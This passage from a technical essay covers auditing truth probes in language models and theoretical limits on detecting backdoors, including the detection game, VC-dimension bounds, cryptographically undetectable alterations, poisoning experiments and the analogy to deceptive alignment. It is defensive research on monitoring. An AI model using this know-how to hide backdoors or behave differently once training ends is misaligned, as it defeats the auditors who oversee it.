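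| The probe reads the wrong property | Good | Works on new subjects and on reworded statements | Refitted direction affects answers here more than the original does |

The auditor could refit by training a new probe on 50 of the infant-dose statements plus ordinary trusted statements, and testing it on the other 50. All statements about the same drug should go on the same side of the split, so that the probe can't do well by learning drug names. If the held-out half has 25 true and 25 false statements, a probe with no information would usually have an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66, while one with a true AUROC of 0.9 would usually score at least 0.81. In Mallen and colleagues' models, a probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts had an AUROC of about 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's, so the models still encoded the right answers in Bob's contexts.

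The training set needs to include the ordinary statements. If the model has the facts about infant doses backwards, a probe trained only on statements about infant doses can get a perfect score by reversing the model's belief. A probe trained on those and the ordinary statements together can't get a perfect score from a weighted sum of the belief and a marker for the subject, for the same reason that mixed fitting was informative in the ally-and-rival game.

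A good score shows that the activations contain something that predicts the right answer, but this could be a cue in the wording, and the model may not use it. A poor score suggests ignorance or a false belief, but the auditor may also have chosen the wrong layer, had too few examples or needed a nonlinear probe. The original probe's error rate can help distinguish ignorance from a false belief, since the probe should be wrong about half the time if the model is ignorant and nearly always if it holds a consistent false belief. The auditor should also ask the model related questions in a setting where it has no reason to lie, to see whether it gives the same false answer each time.

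The auditor then tests whether the refitted probe transfers, without further training, to subjects that were in neither part of the training set, such as veterinary doses, and to reworded statements about infant doses. If it works on all of them, it has probably found a more general truth feature than the original probe did. If it works only on the original wording, it has probably learned a cue in that wording. The auditor can use the sparse autoencoder to choose which rewording to try. For example, if a feature for cautious language contributes most to the errors, the auditor can remove that language and see whether the original probe's classifications change.

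A probe may transfer poorly because its training data wasn't varied enough, so poor transfer doesn't prove that no general feature exists. The model may also hold a false belief even when the probe transfers well. In *Believe It or Not*, a probe could identify most of the implanted falsehoods as false even though the model answered questions and carried out tasks as if many of them were true.

**Intervention.** Finally, the auditor removes each probe's direction from the activations while the model answers questions about infant doses, and removes random directions of similar size for comparison. If removing the original direction changes these answers the same way it changes answers about ordinary facts, the model probably uses that direction to represent truth on this subject too, and the belief itself may be wrong. If only the refitted direction has an effect, the original probe was probably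 reading something else.

Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because the model may hold the same information at other layers or tokens, or the fitting method may have picked a poor direction for interventions. Mallen and colleagues found that directions computed as a difference of averages affected the model's output far more than those from logistic regression, so the auditor should try both. An effect may be only a general push towards "True" or "False", so the auditor should count the flips to each answer separately and check whether the refitted direction can make the answers more accurate.

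## What can be detected in principle

None of the anomaly detectors in the last section has been proven to catch wrong verdicts. The closest result comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a few inputs. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out how rare the affected inputs must be before someone can reliably recognise one.

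### The detection game

They treat detection as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class, such as all linear probes on a model's activations.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks one input, called the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite verdict on the trigger, and it may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of all inputs.
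4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

The defender has the function's full description and can run it on more random inputs. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning against the best possible attacker, and 50% is no better than guessing.

For truth probes, *f* would be a sound probe, *f*\* a probe with a divergence set, and *ε* an upper limit on the divergence mass. The defender judges one input at a time because in 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can alter a model so that no efficient test of the model alone can detect the change, even with access to the weights.

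### VC dimension

The defender's chances of detection depend on how flexible the class of functions is. In a very flexible class, the attacker can change one verdict without changing the others, and the result looks like any other member of the class. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of verdicts.

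A straight line can divide a plane into a "true" side and a "false" side. Three points that don't lie on one line can be labeled true or false in eight ways, and each labeling can be produced by some line. When four points are the corners of a square, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The true bit in Jayabahu's game has this crosswise pattern. Every other arrangement of four points also has a labeling that no line produces, so the VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is 3.

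*A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (2026) starts from the standard result that linear classifiers on *n* numbers have a VC dimension of *n* + 1, which equals their number of adjustable weights. The two need not be equal for other kinds of classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a sine wave with one adjustable parameter, whose VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of verdicts on well-chosen points.

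### The theorem and the voting algorithm

For a class with VC dimension *d*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between two limits:

$$1-15\,d\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{confidence} \;\le\; 1-\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

If either formula gives less than 50%, the limit is 50%, because the defender can always guess. As *d* grows, the confidence tends to 100% exactly when *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. Rarer alterations are therefore easier to recognise, even though rarer faults are harder to catch by labelling random statements.

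The lower limit comes from an algorithm that predicts the original function's verdict on the input and compares it with the verdict the defender received:

1. Draw a small random sample of about 1/(5*ε*) inputs and record the function's own verdicts on them. For *ε* = 0.1%, that is 200 inputs.
2. Using only those verdicts, predict the verdict on the input at hand.
3. Repeat this many times with new samples.
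4. Take a majority vote of the predictions, and flag the input if the vote contradicts the function's actual verdict.

Suppose the defender has received the altered function and the trigger. There is at least an 80% chance that the altered and original functions agree on every input in a sample of 200. If they do, a good prediction from the sample's verdicts matches the original function's verdict on the trigger. The altered function gives the opposite verdict, and the mismatch produces a flag. If the defender has instead received the original function, a good prediction matches its verdict and there is no flag.

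The predictions also have to be accurate. The algorithm uses Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's 1994 prediction method, which has an error rate of at most *d*/*m* when given *m* − 1 examples. The sample must therefore be much larger than *d*, but much smaller than 1/*ε* so that it usually misses the altered inputs. Both are possible only if *d* is much smaller than 1/*ε*.

For instance, a linear probe that uses only the two truth dimensions Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed has a VC dimension of 3. With *ε* = 0.1%, each prediction has an error rate of at most 3/201, or about 1.5%. With enough votes, the proof bounds the majority vote's error rate at twice that on the original function and four times that on the altered one, so the defender wins at least 95.5% of the time.

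An auditor could run the algorithm on a million unlabelled statements without knowing which are true, because the samples contain the probe's own outputs. But the vote reconstructs the original function, including its mistakes. If a sound probe is wrong about 2% of statements, the predictions will mostly reproduce those errors and the algorithm won't flag them.

The 95.5% figure is also based on the assumption that half of the inputs the defender receives are triggers. In the running example, only 100 statements in 100,000 are reversed. The proof allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3% on the original function. At that rate, the algorithm would flag about 3,000 sound verdicts along with at most 100 reversed ones.

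### A linear probe on 8,192 numbers

The activations of Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, so linear probes on them have a VC dimension *d* of 8,193. The threshold 1/*d* is about 0.012%, or 12 statements in 100,000. A slice of 0.1% is about eight times this threshold, so the defender's confidence can be at most 50%.

The algorithm fails because 200 verdicts are too few to determine 8,192 weights. Reducing the error rate to 5% would require about 164,000 verdicts per sample. About 164 of those would be altered, so the predictions would reproduce the fault.

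No other algorithm can do better in the worst case. The attacker can choose 8,192 activation vectors on which linear probes can produce every combination of verdicts, make each vector equally likely as an input, and pick each of the original probe's verdicts by a fair coin toss. Changing the verdict on the trigger affects only 0.012% of inputs and produces a combination that was equally likely to have been the original, so the defender has no evidence of whether the probe was changed.

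In real models, by contrast, statements about similar subjects have similar activations, and a detector might exploit that. The theorem shows that no method works for every distribution of activations, but some method might still work for the activations of a particular model.

Where the guarantee fails, the roughly 3,060 random labels calculated earlier are still enough to find the 0.1% slice. For much rarer faults, neither approach is practical. If one statement in 100,000 is reversed, finding one would take about 300,000 random labels, yet the fault is still too common for the guarantee. For linear probes of this size, the guarantee would reach 95% confidence only if *ε* were below about one in 2.5 million.

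### If only about 100 dimensions matter

The data of Ying and colleagues vary appreciably along fewer than 100 dimensions, so one could use 100 in the theorem instead of 8,192. The VC dimension would then be 101 and the threshold about 1%, ten times the size of the slice. This substitution is an extrapolation that appears in neither their study nor the theorem.

The constants make this less encouraging than it looks. The table gives the two limits on confidence for *ε* = 0.1%.

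| Dimensions the probe can use | VC dimension | Threshold 1/*d* | Guaranteed confidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 9 | 11% | 86.5% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 101 | 1.0% | 50% | 95% |
| 8,192 | 8,193 | 0.012% | 50% | 50% |

With 100 dimensions, the theorem no longer rules out detection, but doesn't guarantee it either. The factor of 15 in the lower limit is probably loose, so the true figure may be well above 50%.

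The more basic objection is that the VC dimension does not depend on how much the data vary. A probe can put a large weight on a dimension that barely varies and use it to change a verdict. The lower figure would be valid only if the auditor restricted the probe, for example by projecting every activation onto 100 fixed directions before fitting, and that could discard the information the probe needs. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found in 18 models that directions with little variance and little direct influence on the next word still affect what the model goes on to write. A rare subject might also have its own direction that adds almost nothing to the overall variance, and the projection would remove it.

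The number of relevant dimensions is also not a fixed property of a model. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the signal separating correct from incorrect answers occupies 2 to 8 dimensions, which would correspond to the first two rows of the table. But *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small models, a full linear probe's advantage over a single direction grew with the share of facts the model could not produce. More dimensions may therefore matter on obscure subjects, which are the ones an auditor has the most reason to worry about.

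### The computational limit

The theorem does not limit the defender's computing time, and the prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues show that a faster learning method can often replace it. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, such as linear classifiers, also has an efficient defence if *ε* is small enough.

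Larger classes of functions may have no efficient defence. Under cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can choose an efficiently computable function, change its output on a single input and scramble the program so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because *ε* is tiny. This computational limit doesn't apply to a linear probe on fixed activations, but it could apply to the whole function that turns a sentence into a verdict, which includes the language model.

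ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. It says it is much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still understand little of how such networks work.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to worry less about flaws that come from training labels. If an attacker can install a hidden rule in a model just by training it on labelled examples, the rule can be learned from such examples, so a defender with as many examples of the same kind can recover it by running the same training.

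In one experiment, Kaneko trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply to certain lists of 16 numbers. When the rule for choosing these lists depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models learned it with a balanced accuracy of 86% to 94%, and models trained as defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a random secret weight for every position, both the attacker's and the defenders' models stayed at chance on new lists, although the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples.

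This result is relevant because a truth probe's fault is more likely to come from its training labels than from deliberate cryptography. But the defender needs examples labelled by whether the hidden rule applies. Kaneko could get these labels by checking whether a model gave the fixed reply. A truth probe's wrong verdicts look the same as its right ones, so to label examples, the auditor would already need to know the truth about infant doses.

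Repairing a fault may be no easier than finding one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that, for functions with no exploitable structure, a defender who can see only inputs and outputs cannot repair a corrupted function more efficiently than by relearning it from correct examples.

### Detection by inspecting the computation

The voting algorithm uses only the function's verdicts. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also give a defence for decision trees that is based on how the tree reaches its verdict. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the verdict at the end of the path. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about 0.1% of them reach the end of a given path of ten different questions. A change that affects very few inputs therefore requires a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. Random inputs seldom follow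 long paths in a tree of limited size, so the defender can flag any input that follows one. This takes a single run of the tree, without any samples or votes.

A neural network has no obvious equivalent of path length. Looking for components that receive an unusual combination of signals can fail, as a counterexample by Thomas Read shows. Read constructed two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, which is about one in a million when there are 20 input bits. Yet on random inputs, every component of the altered formula receives each possible combination of its own signals at least an eighth of the time. A detector that checked the components one by one would therefore find nothing rare, even on the input where the formulas disagree.

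A defence might start by rewriting the altered formula so that one component does have a rare state on the trigger, which is possible for formulas but an open problem for language models. The practical anomaly detectors described earlier use many activations jointly, which avoids the weakness of checking components separately, but there is no comparable proof for them.

### How well the game fits truth probes

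The game was designed to model a different failure, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it detects that training is over. The paper that introduced the game identifies the random trigger as the flaw in that analogy. The random trigger is also a problem when the game is applied to truth probes.

Suppose a detector fails on every statement about infant doses and works perfectly on everything else. A random trigger falls on that subject once in 1,000 draws, and the defender receives the trigger in only half of the games, so the failure lowers the defender's confidence by just 0.05 percentage points. A guarantee of 95.5% therefore doesn't rule out missing the whole subject, much as a high average accuracy doesn't rule out a probe that is reversed on a small slice of inputs. Ruling out the detector's failure would require confidence above 99.95%, but with a VC dimension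 of 3 the upper limit is already 99.9%.

Real divergences can also follow an incentive, as with sycophantic answers, and nothing about that resembles a random draw.

The assumption that a sound original function exists is even more important. If a probe is reversed on infant doses because its training data contained none, the vote has no sound version to recover. Most of the small samples that the algorithm draws would contain no infant doses either, so new probes fitted to them may well be reversed in the same way. The vote would then return the wrong verdict. ARC raises the same objection for its own case, where learning a new model from scratch could reproduce the behaviour the defender is trying to detect.

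Christiano, Hilton and colleagues give an example in which a fault is present from the start and no defender can do better than guess. Each function in their example class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, so the class has a VC dimension of only 1. If the attacker may choose the original function after seeing the trigger, the attacker picks the one that outputs 1 there, then picks an altered function that outputs 1 on some other random input. The defender sees an ordinary member of the class giving the ordinary output 0. The attacker has removed an oddity instead of adding one, and the two functions are symmetrical apart from the order in which the attacker chose them.

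Two truth probes that disagree only on infant doses have the same symmetry. If neither came first, the auditor needs outside evidence to decide which is sound. In the game, one comes before the other, which breaks the symmetry. The voting algorithm can therefore succeed without labels where Friedl and colleagues' theorem allows a purely behavioural method to fail.

Another defence in the same study may depend less on this assumption. It randomly picks a function from those that mostly agree with the given one, favouring the closest, instead of learning new functions from samples. It flags the input if the two functions disagree on it. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The researchers see some hope that it could also detect faults in the original function, but have no proof. They suggest approximating it by making small random changes to a network's parameters. Small changes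 to a linear probe's weights mostly flip verdicts close to the cut-off, so this approximation would probably miss a subset of inputs on which the probe is confidently wrong.

In other respects the game makes detection harder than it is in practice. The attacker knows the defender's method and chooses the worst possible inputs, but ordinary training has no such attacker. The defender also knows nothing about how the function was made. ARC suggests giving the defender that information, and notes that in the cryptographic construction, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger. The auditor of a truth probe often has comparable information in the list of training statements. If the list contains nothing about infant doses, the auditor can label statements on that subject first.
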